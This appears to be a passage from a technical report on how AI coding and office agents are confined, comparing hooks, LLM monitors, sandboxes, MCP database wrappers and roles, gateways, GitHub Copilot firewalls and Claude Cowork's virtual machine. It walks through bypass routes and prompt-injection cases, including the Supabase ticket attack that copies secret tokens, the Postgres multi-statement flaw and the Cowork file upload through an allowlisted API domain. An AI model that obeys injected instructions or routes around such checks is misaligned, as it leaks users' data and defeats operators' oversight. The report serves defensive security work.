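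An exercise in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has the reader run a script that tries to open a denied `.env` file, first with the sandbox off and then with it on. Only the second attempt fails, so denying the file doesn't by itself stop the script from reading it. The handbook also notes that the secret stays in the session transcript after the first attempt, so turning the sandbox on afterwards doesn't undo the exposure.

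The sandbox might not have changed every result, though. According to Anthropic, a retry outside the sandbox normally needs no approval in bypass mode, so the file write might have failed at first and then succeeded. The built-in file tools might still have changed the settings files.

The network result is harder to predict, because whether the sandbox's proxy would have blocked the test request depends on the kind of address the researchers used. Even when unlisted hosts are allowed, as they normally are in bypass mode, the proxy refuses hostnames that lead only to the machine itself or to certain local addresses, including one that cloud providers use for machine credentials. It lets through permitted hostnames that lead to ordinary private network addresses.

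Anthropic warns that on Linux, the sandbox's isolation program can fail in a container without special privileges, and offers a weaker setting for that situation. A researcher running the comparison inside containers would also have to confirm that the sandbox was working before comparing results, and report which setting they had used.

### The audit of defences

Li and colleagues also graded common defences by Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. They ask whether a defence is non-bypassable, tamper-proof and verifiable. A selection of the grades shows the general pattern:

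| Defence | Non-bypassable | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement outside the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Here "verifiable" means someone can check the policy in advance. The researchers based these grades on argument, and none of the thirteen experiments directly tested whether an agent could get around a hook.

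The "yes" for hooks is right only for tool calls. If the harness runs a hook before every call to a tool, the model can't call that tool without triggering the hook. But Anderson's requirement covers every reference to the protected resource, and a program started by the shell can open a file without making another tool call.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that a check outside the model is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers", and their full list of mechanisms describes hooks and permission rules as bypassable by a command with an equivalent effect. The "yes" in the audit is consistent with this only if it means that nothing on the path a hook covers can skip the hook. It can't mean that the hook protects a file on every path, which an operator would normally want to know.

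OpenAI was more cautious about Codex's hooks. Its May 2026 documentation calls the hook that runs before a tool call "a useful guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". At that time, the hook intercepted only simple shell calls, not file-writing, web-search or MCP tools. OpenAI described the feature as unfinished, so later versions may cover more. A general "yes" for hooks doesn't show how much coverage can differ between products and versions.

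The grade for tamper-proofing also depends on the product's configuration. Codex can load hooks from its settings file, and the settings experiment showed that an agent in bypass mode could write to its settings. OpenAI requires someone to review and trust a hook before it runs, unless an administrator manages it. This should stop an agent from quietly adding its own hook, but it doesn't by itself stop the agent from removing one from a file it can edit. The experiment didn't test whether Codex would accept such a change.

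The same audit gives other defences outside the model a "yes" for bypassing and tampering, including monitors that judge actions as the agent works. The researchers tested two monitors that are themselves models, one in Claude Code's auto mode and the other Codex's reviewer. They made each monitor's reply fail in five ways, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. The action was blocked in all ten cases, usually after one to three minutes of retries. This is good evidence that actions aren't automatically approved when a monitor fails.

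The researchers sent the monitors only harmless actions and used gpt-6.1-sol in place of the products' usual monitoring models, so the test is not evidence that the monitors recognise harmful actions. Codex's reviewer approved all 30 actions, while Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. Its refusal of the other included advice that the agent could try another tool. That advice is helpful after a mistaken refusal, but after a correct one it would point the agent towards a route with a different check.

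Both monitors also receive the text of the action, which the agent writes. Codex's reviewer also receives the agent's justification and tool output, and the harness stores its verdict in a file that the agent can change. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves the monitor insufficiently independent of what it judges, but they didn't try to persuade either monitor to approve a dangerous action.

Sandboxes get the top grade, but as with hooks, how much the grade means depends on what is covered. Li and colleagues describe a host sandbox as enclosing the whole agent, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses only its shell commands, and Codex's covers shell commands and built-in file operations. Codex also uses approval prompts for MCP tools, and always asks for approval when a tool is labelled destructive. This last safeguard depends on the tool's author labelling it correctly.

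## Read-only database tools: wrapper checks and database roles

Li and colleagues mainly tested the harness and the operating environment. Database tools are useful for comparing the other two places, the tool wrapper and the target service. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions about customer orders without changing the orders. The wrapper can check or enclose each query, or it can log in with a database account that has no permission to write. Vendors describe both approaches as read-only, but only the account's permissions still prevent writes when the wrapper misinterprets a query.

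### The reference Postgres server

In November 2024 Anthropic released a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL (usually called Postgres), a widely used open-source database. The server was an example that other developers could copy or run as it was. It let an agent list tables, inspect their structure and run queries in SQL, the standard database language.

The wrapper ran each query in a transaction, a group of statements that the database handles as a unit. It took a connection from a shared pool, started the transaction in read-only mode, sent the agent's query, cancelled the transaction and returned the connection to the pool. While a read-only transaction is open, Postgres refuses any statement that would change data, so an agent that tried to delete every table would get an error.

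The design is appealing because the wrapper doesn't need to parse SQL, but it works only if the transaction stays open until the whole request has run. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the wrapper was written for one statement per request, but the database library underneath accepted several. A request could therefore end the transaction and then run more statements with all the permissions of the database account. An attacker didn't need access to the server. In Datadog's example, a customer types a message into a chatbot that uses the server.

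By Anderson's standard, this mechanism wasn't tamper-proof. Postgres enforced the read-only transaction correctly, but the text under restriction could also end the restriction.

The patch makes the library treat each request as a prepared statement, which permits only one statement, and closes the connection after every call. The fix was slow to reach users. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025 and supplied the patch. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fix on the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed its repository on 29 May and archived the server the same day, along with others it considered unready for production. But as of August, the packages that developers would normally install still contained the flaw, so the repaired code in the repository didn't match the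 code they were running. One of these packages had about 21,000 downloads a week.

### What a database role changes

A Postgres role is an account, or a group of accounts, with a set of permissions. An administrator can let a role read a table without letting it add, change or delete rows. Postgres checks these permissions as it executes each statement, regardless of how many statements arrive together or how they are written. If the reference server had logged in with such a role, nobody could have deleted data by leaving the transaction early.

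Datadog recommends a restricted role in any case, but found a problem that the role doesn't solve. The server reused connections, so a setting changed by one request could still apply to the next. For example, a request could make the query time limit so short that other users' queries failed. This can make the database temporarily unusable, and a ban on writing doesn't prevent it because no data changes. Closing the connection after each call prevents the problem.

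Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a Postgres MCP server whose wrapper checks queries against a list of forbidden SQL. AWS's September security bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data despite the read-only restriction. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a worse gap, which could let a query run operating-system commands on the database's host. It affected only databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the MCP server's database role was a superuser or had permission to start programs, so the same query would have failed under a more limited role.

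Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws, but AWS still calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control" and treats the list of forbidden SQL as an extra layer. A more sophisticated wrapper can parse each query and examine its structure. The news site Forkast reported a gap in one such wrapper, Postgres MCP Pro, and also advised restricting the role, in this case by removing its access to files on the database server.

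These cases don't show how often each method fails, because researchers publish flaws in shared software, while a mistake in one company's database permissions usually stays private. The better argument for a database role is that Postgres itself interprets the statement, checks the permission and carries out the action. A wrapper has to predict what Postgres will do, which is hard because SQL is a large language.

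An operator can also use both methods together. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a separate tool for read-only SQL that runs with the privileges of the logged-in database user, so the operator can restrict those privileges too.

### Supabase: a read-only user and row-level security

Supabase, a company that hosts Postgres databases, also combines wrapper checks with a database role in its MCP server. In read-only mode, the SQL tool runs every query as a Postgres user that can't write, and the wrapper disables the other tools that make changes. Supabase's July 2026 documentation names eleven of these, including tools that pause a project, deploy code and change storage settings. These actions go through Supabase's own platform rather than SQL, so a database role couldn't block them.

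Developers have to turn on read-only mode. Supabase recommends it, and its dashboard includes the setting in the server address it generates, but someone who writes the address by hand can leave the setting out. The SQL tool can then write to the database. If the address also doesn't name a project, the server can reach every project that its credential permits.

Read-only mode doesn't determine which rows the agent can read. Supabase applications normally control this with row-level security, a Postgres feature that uses policies to determine which rows each role can see or change. For example, a policy might let customers see only their own support tickets. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists the roles that its API uses: `anon` for visitors who haven't logged in, `authenticated` for users who have, and `service_role` for elevated access that bypasses row-level security.

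The bypass covers row policies but not table permissions. Snap's documentation for its cloud platform explains that Postgres checks a role's permissions on the table before applying row policies. Even `service_role` gets an error if it has no permission on the table, but if it has permission to read the table, it gets every row. Supabase's *Securing your data* therefore tells developers to use the `service_role` key only on their own servers.

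Read-only mode uses a different database user, `supabase_read_only_user`. Supabase's standard database setup gives this user a built-in Postgres role for reading all data. The setup also exempts the user from row-level security, which the built-in role doesn't do, according to PostgreSQL. An agent in read-only mode can therefore read every customer's tickets, although no customer can.

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis described how an attacker could exploit an agent's broad access. In their scenario, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts it, a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by the attacker, contains instructions to copy a table of secret tokens into that ticket. The agent works as `service_role`, so row policies don't hide the table from it, and the attacker can read the tokens once the agent has copied them.

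In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, bilharmer (2025) replied for Supabase that row-level security remained fully enforced, although the MCP server might operate at a higher privilege. Both statements are true, but the first isn't very reassuring, because a row policy does not protect against a role that is exempt from it. bilharmer also wrote that there was no reported case of a customer losing data this way.

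Read-only mode would have stopped the final step, writing the secrets into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, and might have sent them elsewhere with a browser, a mail tool or a shell. bilharmer calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, and advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data.

Supabase has since made it easier to restrict the credential. In May 2026, its instructions for connecting through a manually created OAuth app (a registered program that users authorise to act for them) still called for write access to every available scope. In October, Supabase (2026) made scoped personal access tokens available to everyone. *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool requires, and a token gives access only to the tools its permissions allow. Read-only permission on the database is enough to call the SQL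 tool, so an operator should still turn on read-only mode, which controls which Postgres user runs the query.

The token also has no effect on commands that log in with the database password. The password that a developer sets when creating a project belongs to `postgres`, a role with administrative privileges. If an agent with a shell finds this password in a project's `.env` file, it can connect to the database directly, bypassing both the token and the MCP server's read-only mode.

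The table compares the two kinds of limit for an agent that has a database tool and a shell.

| Action | Wrapper check | Read-only database role |
|---|---|---|
| Write through the SQL tool | Blocked if the wrapper interprets the query correctly | Blocked |
| Write from the shell with the tool's own database account | Missed; the query doesn't pass through the wrapper | Blocked |
| Write from the shell with the administrator's password | Missed, for the same reason | Missed; the password belongs to another role |
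| Pause the project through another tool | Blocked if the wrapper disables that tool | Missed; the request isn't a database query |
| Read another customer's rows | Blocked only if the wrapper has a rule about it | Depends on the role's table permissions and row policies |

### Two readings of one request

The wrapper in the reference Postgres server treated a request as one statement, but the database executed it as several. Any check outside the target service can fail this way if the checker and the service interpret the same request differently. Gateways are especially exposed because they often translate, shorten or redirect requests.

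Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three such mismatches in agentgateway, an open-source gateway. In one, when the gateway translated a tool call into a request to an ordinary web service, an argument meant for a single field, such as one part of the web address, could alter other parts of the request. A check could therefore have approved the argument as a harmless customer number when the service received something quite different.

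Another researcher had already found the same fault in three other gateways, Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. The projects used different programming languages, so the cause was probably a shared design mistake rather than a slip in one program. From version 0.12.0, agentgateway encodes values so that they stay in their fields and no longer lets arguments replace protected headers.

Guan found another mismatch in how agentgateway inspected long requests. To limit memory use, agentgateway gave the security policy only the first part of an oversized request, without indicating that the rest was missing, and then forwarded the whole request to the service. A rule against a forbidden value could therefore miss the value if it appeared after that first part.

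Since agentgateway 1.4.0, the policy gets the request body only if the body is complete, and a rule that needs a missing body fails to evaluate. A deny rule that fails to evaluate doesn't block the request, so agentgateway's documentation recommends using allow or require rules where a failure must block it.

The third mismatch involved two services behind the same gateway. Agentgateway could choose the policy based on the address in the current request but reuse a connection from an earlier session. It could then apply one service's permissive rules to a call that went to the other, more sensitive service. Version 1.4.0 checks that the address and the connection match. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol sessions, which removes this problem but not the other two mismatches.

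In that version of MCP, clients also now copy details such as the tool's name from the body of a request into its headers, so that a gateway can route the call without reading the body. If the names differ, the gateway might approve the tool named in the header while the server runs the one named in the body. The protocol requires servers to reject such requests. This requirement doesn't apply to servers on older versions, so a gateway that bases its policy on headers should also check the protocol version.

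### Read-only labels are hints

MCP servers can label their tools as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or interacting with outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes all of these labels as hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

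A read-only label can be wrong even when the tool's author is trustworthy. Anthropic intended its Postgres server to be read-only, but a read-only label on its query tool would have been false.

A client should assume that a tool with no label can change or destroy data and contact outside systems. Many servers provide no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these assumptions. Clients most often use labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a false read-only label can let a tool run without that confirmation.

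A label restricts nothing unless other software acts on it, as Google Cloud's access policies can. Even then, the restriction is no more accurate than the label. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

They also point out that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use. An email search tool may be read-only in every sense, but an agent that also reads hostile text and can send messages could use it to steal private data.

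### Rules that only a wrapper can express

Database permissions cover roles, tables, rows and operations, while many business rules are about other things. Suppose a support agent may refund up to $50 to a customer with an open complaint. Its database role needs permission to add refunds, and an ordinary permission to add rows would also cover a refund of $5,000. A wrapper can provide a refund tool with separate fields for the order and the amount, and reject any amount over the limit. It can also confirm that the complaint is open and limit the number of refunds per hour. (MCP already requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools.)

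A database programmer could write some of these rules into Postgres itself. But Postgres can't link the refund to an agent or customer conversation unless the wrapper passes that information on.

Microsoft promotes such checks through its Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026. Before each call, the toolkit applies written rules to decide whether the agent may use that tool with those arguments at that time. It evaluates each call separately and doesn't yet recognise a harmful sequence of permitted calls. For example, a hundred $50 refunds would each satisfy a per-refund limit, so the operator also needs a limit on the total.

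Narrow tools make wrapper checks much easier. If the wrapper writes the query and the model supplies only an order number and an amount, the wrapper has no free-form SQL to misinterpret. Traditional applications work this way, but Datadog notes that agents often need more open-ended tools. A company could offer free-form SQL for reading and narrow tools for changes, with a separate database role for each.

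The $50 limit holds only if the agent has no other way to add a refund. The role for free-form queries must not have permission to write to the refunds table, and the agent must not be able to get the refund tool's password. The password is harder to protect if the wrapper runs on the agent's machine, where the agent's programs might read it from the wrapper's environment variables, as in Li and colleagues' tests. The wrapper should therefore run under a different user account or on a different machine.

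## GitHub Copilot: a firewall around the shell

Running a tool wrapper separately from the agent protects the wrapper's password, but can also put the wrapper outside the agent's network controls. This happens even on a single machine with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, whose firewall restricts shell commands but leaves MCP servers free to connect to any address.

A developer assigns the cloud agent a task, and the agent edits the code and opens a pull request for people to review. The agent works in a virtual machine on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. The firewall also runs there, as a control in the operating environment.

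### What the firewall allows

The firewall is on by default and allows outbound traffic only to destinations on an allowlist. According to GitHub, it always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds package sources for common operating systems and programming languages, container registries and certificate authorities. This lets the agent install most of what a project needs.

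Administrators can add their own entries as domains or URLs. An entry for the domain `packages.example.com` also allows its subdomains, such as `prod.packages.example.com`. An entry for `https://packages.example.com/project-1/` allows only that path and anything below it, on that exact host and over HTTPS. A URL is safer for a host that many projects share, because a domain entry would let the agent reach all of them.

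GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisation owners could manage the firewall for all their repositories at once. By default, each repository's administrators decide whether to use it. An owner can force it on everywhere and add entries that repository administrators can't delete. Repository administrators can also add entries unless the owner turns off a separate setting, so an owner who wants one fixed list has to force the firewall on and turn off that setting.

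When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the description of a new pull request or to a comment on an existing one. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that made the request. A reviewer can often tell from this whether the agent was missing an ordinary package source or doing something suspicious.

### One upload by different routes

Suppose a program on the agent's machine tries to upload a log file to `logs.example.net`, which isn't on the allowlist. If the agent started the program through its Bash shell tool, the firewall blocks the upload and the warning appears.

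If the agent calls a tool on a local MCP server and the server uploads the log, the firewall doesn't check the connection, because it covers only processes that the agent starts through the Bash tool. The upload goes through without a warning. The firewall also doesn't check uploads from an MCP server on another company's machine, because it operates only within the GitHub Actions environment.

The upload could also happen before the model does anything. A repository can define setup steps that prepare the machine for the agent, for example by installing packages. The firewall doesn't cover processes that these steps start, so a malicious package could upload the log while it installs. The firewall should block the same upload if the agent installs the package from its shell.

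A program that starts during setup can keep running while the agent works. If it accepts requests from the agent and makes connections on the agent's behalf, it gives the agent an unfiltered route to the network, much like the package service in the OpenAI incident.

In *Securing GitHub Copilot in GitHub Actions with Harden-Runner*, Kurmi (2025) recorded the network traffic of one real task with a monitor from the security company StepSecurity. While the MCP servers were starting, one process contacted Copilot's own service and another downloaded ten packages from a public registry. Different processes later fetched the Python packages for the task. This fits GitHub's description of MCP servers as separate from the shell. But every connection went to a legitimate service, so the recording doesn't show whether the firewall would have stopped an MCP server from contacting an unapproved host.

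GitHub gave the same limits in its July and August 2026 documentation. Both times, it also warned that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall, and this warning presumably applies even to shell commands.

### What "firewall enabled" means

An administrator could easily mistake the firewall setting for a limit on the whole agent. The setting appears on a page called "Internet access", with a warning that disabling the firewall allows Copilot to connect to any host. This suggests that enabling it prevents Copilot from connecting to unapproved hosts.

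A quick test could support that conclusion, as with the office agent's mail tool, because the firewall blocks a forbidden page if the agent tries to fetch it from its shell. The administrator might later take a pull request with no warning as evidence that no data left the machine, but the lack of a warning means only that the firewall didn't block anything.

GitHub lists the limits on the same page and says the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". In its security records, a company could more accurately state that commands in the cloud agent's shell can reach only the listed addresses. It would then need to record separately the MCP servers and setup steps, and what each can reach. It would also need to consider how the agent could misuse a listed address.

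### Why setup and tool servers stay outside

Setup often needs more network access than the agent's task does. If a setup step downloads packages from a company's private registry, the agent can build the project later without access to the registry. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives a similar reason for the design of a related product, where moving more setup into the agent's container would have meant allowing more addresses through its firewall. Setup steps can also install security software before the agent starts, as Kurmi did with the monitor.

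An MCP server outside the firewall can give the agent limited use of a service that the shell can't reach. For example, the agent could look up one error in a company's monitoring system without giving every shell command access to the whole system. This works well if the server's tools are narrow, but a tool that fetches any address the model supplies would let the agent bypass the firewall.

The server's credentials need protection too. GitHub notes that on an ordinary GitHub Actions machine, every process can read the environment variables and configuration files that contain the keys for MCP servers. The firewall might stop a shell command from using a stolen key to access the monitoring system, but the agent could still copy the key into a public pull request.

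### The Agentic Workflow Firewall

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which is generally available, uses AI agents for recurring jobs such as sorting issues and investigating failed tests. It also runs on GitHub Actions, but its firewall encloses the whole agent.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent runs in a container, and network rules redirect its web traffic to a proxy in another container. The proxy checks each domain against an allowlist. This covers traffic from both the agent's shell commands and its built-in web tools. Before the agent starts, the setup process drops its permission to change the network rules, which helps meet Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be tamper-proof.

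A gateway starts the MCP servers in separate containers and keeps their credentials away from the agent. The agent must reach the gateway through the proxy, but the documentation is less clear about where the servers can connect. It says the firewall mediates all outgoing traffic and custom MCP servers have their own domain allowlists. Yet its network diagram places the gateway and GitHub's MCP server outside the firewall's network, and GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* guarantees filtering only for containers on that network. Operators should therefore test what each server can reach instead of assuming the agent's allowlist applies.

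A network allowlist also can't stop the agent from publishing a secret on GitHub, because the agent needs to reach GitHub for its work. The agent therefore has only read access to GitHub while it runs. It can propose issues, comments and pull requests, but a component called Safe Outputs holds them until the agent finishes. Fixed rules then remove secrets and limit the types and number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run. A separate job with write access publishes whatever passes.

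A second AI agent also checks the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. By default it uses the same AI engine as the workflow, so hostile text that misled the first agent might mislead the second. The fixed rules don't have this weakness, but they may miss a secret in an unfamiliar form.

### Local sandboxing in Copilot CLI

Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line agent for a developer's own machine. GitHub (2026) released a preview of its local sandbox in June, which covered only shell commands. GitHub (2026) released the finished version in October and said it could also cover local MCP servers "where supported". According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, Copilot CLI now runs MCP servers inside the sandbox by default. Claude Code, by contrast, runs local MCP servers outside its built-in shell sandbox.

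The sandbox is off unless the developer turns it on or the company's managed settings require it. Once on, it still allows outgoing internet connections by default. To get an egress allowlist, the developer or the company has to add rules that allow particular hosts. The sandbox then blocks most others.

Allowing `example.com` in the cloud agent's firewall also allows its subdomains, such as `api.example.com`. In Copilot CLI, a subdomain needs its own entry or a wildcard. An administrator who copies a list from Copilot CLI to the cloud agent may therefore allow more than intended.

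Enforcement of the rules also depends on the operating system. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox forces every connection through a local proxy that applies the rules. On Windows, a program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly. Windows developers who need a firm limit can block outgoing connections altogether, but this also stops package downloads and other ordinary work.

The sandbox is stricter than Claude Code's about reading files. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, it blocks most of the home directory unless the developer grants access. It also gives commands placeholders instead of real Git and GitHub credentials, as Claude Code's sandbox can. But by default it lets commands read the settings of common developer tools, including access tokens for package registries. Outgoing connections are also allowed by default, so a malicious command could read such a token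 and send it to an outside server.

Some actions still happen outside the sandbox. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, from August 2026, explains that the agent's built-in file tools run inside the Copilot program itself, so the operating system doesn't restrict them, and describes their compliance with the file rules as best-effort. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that built-in tools in Microsoft's code editor also run outside the sandbox and are subject to separate permission checks.

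Like Claude Code, Copilot can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The retry bypasses the proxy and may give the command real credentials. A company can forbid these retries. If its settings require the sandbox but still permit retries, a developer can turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session.

The table compares how the three boundaries treat an upload to an unlisted host. The result for the local sandbox applies when someone has turned the sandbox on and set up a list of allowed hosts.

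| Route | Cloud agent's firewall | Agentic Workflow Firewall | Copilot CLI's local sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked on macOS and Linux; on Windows, missed if the program ignores the proxy |
| Local MCP server | Missed | Depends on the server's own network limits | The same as a shell command by default |
| Setup before the agent starts | Missed | Missed; setup takes place outside the agent's container | Missed; the sandbox covers only what Copilot runs |
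| Onward request from a remote MCP server | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Allowlists of MCP servers

A company can also restrict which MCP servers its developers use with Copilot. GitHub offers two ways to do this, one much stronger than the other.

One method is for the company to publish its own registry of approved MCP servers and choose the "Registry only" setting. GitHub says this allows only servers from the registry to run. But GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* explains that Copilot compares only the server's name or ID, and that users can get around the check by editing configuration files. The setting can prevent honest mistakes, but it can't stop someone from running an unapproved server under an approved name. This method is still in preview, and GitHub no longer recommends it.

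GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) introduced the recommended method in August, which uses a settings file that the company controls. An administrator can identify a remote server by its URL and a local server by the exact command and arguments that start it. Administrators can still use names for convenience, but GitHub warns that names are "not a security control" because users can rename servers. An allowlist that uses only names would therefore still have the old weakness.

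Matching the URL or command is much stronger, but it only controls which server Copilot connects to or starts, not what the server can do afterwards. A local server could also change while its command stays the same, for example if the command runs the latest version of a package. The company still has to restrict the server's network access and credentials.

GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* says GitHub plans to support the settings file in more products. In August, the allowlist applied in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code. GitHub didn't list the cloud agent, and the cloud agent's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers.

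## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine and an approved domain

GitHub put a firewall around its cloud agent's shell and left MCP servers outside it. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine, then later moved parts of the agent out, mostly for practical reasons. Researchers had already found a way to get files out of the early version through a domain that Anthropic had approved because the domain was its own.

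### The original design

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor keeps the two apart. According to Anthropic, Cowork's first version used Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors, and its VM had a separate Linux kernel, file system and set of processes.

The user chose a workspace folder, and Cowork mounted it in the VM so programs there could open it like any other folder. Cowork also mounted a `.claude` folder. Programs in the VM couldn't open the computer's other files because those files didn't exist inside the VM.

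The VM also ran the agent loop, the part of the harness that sends the conversation to the model, receives its tool calls and has them carried out. The model itself ran on Anthropic's servers. Local MCP servers ran in the VM too, so they had the same limits on files and network addresses as shell commands.

The user's login credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and never entered the VM, so a misled agent couldn't leak them. For each session, the VM received a separate token that had a narrower scope than the user's login and could be revoked without affecting that login.

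Anthropic also gave Cowork no way to grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, but Cowork had no program that could allow this.

The agent could still damage the workspace. To limit this, Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent write to files but not delete them. The second option offers only limited protection, because an agent that can write to a file can usually replace its contents.

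The VM also didn't limit what the agent did through connectors, which link Cowork to outside services such as a mailbox. If a user connected a mailbox with permission to send, the agent could email a file from the workspace without breaking out of the VM.

### Moving the agent loop and MCP servers out

When the agent loop ran inside the VM, any failure while the VM was starting made Cowork unusable, and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept the VM for running shell commands and code that the model writes.

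Anthropic says moving the agent loop out of the VM had minimal security impact because the VM still enforces file and network limits on the code that runs inside it. That is true of the code, but other tools moved out with the loop. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, from June 2026, lists file reads and writes, web fetches and local MCP servers among the tools that run directly on the computer. A permission system in the desktop application now has to keep the file tools inside the connected folders.

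For file tools, enforcement moved from the operating environment to the agent interface. In the original design, a mistake in a file tool could affect only what Cowork had mounted. On the user's computer, a mistake in the application's check could expose other files. For example, if the check doesn't follow links before deciding whether a path is allowed, a link in a connected folder could lead to a file outside it.

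In a separate change, Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the VM for three reasons. They were harder to audit inside it, VM updates could break their dependencies, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as a local database. The last reason is the most convincing, since those servers had to run outside the VM anyway. But it doesn't explain why the others had to move too. Copilot CLI, for example, keeps its local servers sandboxed by default.

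A local MCP server runs outside the VM, with the same permissions as any other program the user runs. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which of these servers to allow. On managed computers, they can turn off local MCP servers and desktop extensions, but this setting doesn't limit which files a server can open while it is running.

In the version of Cowork for US government agencies, shell commands always run in the VM and need no approval, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. They therefore remain within the absolute boundary that Anthropic wanted for people who can't judge such commands. But the agent can ask to add another folder to the session, and the user decides whether to allow it. This division is probably reasonable, because most people can judge whether an agent should have access to their tax folder.

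The VM has also had problems. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had gained access to a Mac's files from Cowork, and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the issue.

### From the user's computer to the cloud

Cowork has changed again since Anthropic's May account. In July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers by default, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Rieseberg explains that people disliked the disk space and battery power a local VM used and its effect on performance, and that their work stopped when they closed the laptop.

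Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that the agent loop and the code now run in the same temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't connect to private network addresses, so the agent can't use it to reach a company's internal systems. Existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally, but on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks that users started on their computers before October 6.

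The agent loop therefore runs inside a boundary again, but part of the agent's work still happens on the user's computer. When a cloud session needs a local file, it sends a request to the desktop application, which checks the user's permissions and opens files only in connected folders. Local MCP servers also stay on the computer, and cloud sessions use them through the same application.

| Part of Cowork | Limits in a local session | Limits in a cloud session |
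|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the model's code | The VM's file and network limits | The cloud sandbox and a network proxy outside it |
| File tools, for files on the user's computer | The desktop application's folder rules | The same |
| Web fetch tool | The company's egress allowlist, applied by the desktop application | Search results and addresses the user has shared; the allowlist doesn't apply |
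| Local MCP servers | The user's ordinary permissions, with no VM around them | The same, once the desktop application permits the call |
| Connectors to outside services | Tool permissions and the credential scope at the service; the allowlist doesn't apply | The same |

In a local session, the egress allowlist covers both shell commands and web fetches. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that in the cloud it doesn't cover web fetches, which Anthropic's servers make outside the session's sandbox. An administrator who tested the allowlist on a desktop installation would need to test it again after moving to the cloud.

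Computer use, in which the model controls the screen, has no sandbox in either case. The user approves each application, but the agent can then use it to change or delete files outside the connected folders. Cowork's usual prompt before permanently deleting a file doesn't appear.

### Files sent to another customer's account

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's preview launched, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on it. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* attributes the attack to a weakness in Claude's code execution environment that was known before Cowork existed.

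Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of domains. Willison (2026) explained in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list included the domain of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. Cowork needs the API to function, but the API also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

Anthropic describes the attack in its May account. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The network proxy checked the destination and let the traffic through because Anthropic's API was on the list, so the files arrived in the attacker's account.

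Other controls also worked as designed without stopping the upload. The VM limited the agent to the workspace, but the files the attacker wanted were there. Cowork kept the user's credentials out of the VM, but the attacker supplied a different key. The target service accepted the upload because that key was valid and its scope included uploads to the account it belonged to.

Anthropic groups this case with its phishing exercise against Claude Code and concludes that defences in the model couldn't have helped in either, because there was nothing anomalous to catch. This argument is more convincing for the phishing exercise, where the user submitted the harmful instructions. In the Cowork case, the instructions came from a file, and nothing suggests the user wanted to send documents to a stranger. Anthropic says it now scans untrusted content for this kind of instruction. A scan might have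 caught the attack, but it could also have missed it, so the proxy still needed fixing.

### A destination or everything reachable there

After the attack, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because each entry lets the agent use every function reachable at that domain. Anthropic says it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

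An operator who treats an entry as a filter checks whether the domain's owner is trustworthy, and Anthropic's API passes because Anthropic trusts itself. If the operator treats the entry as a grant, the check is what anyone could do at that domain with any account. At Anthropic's API, that included storing files where another customer could collect them.

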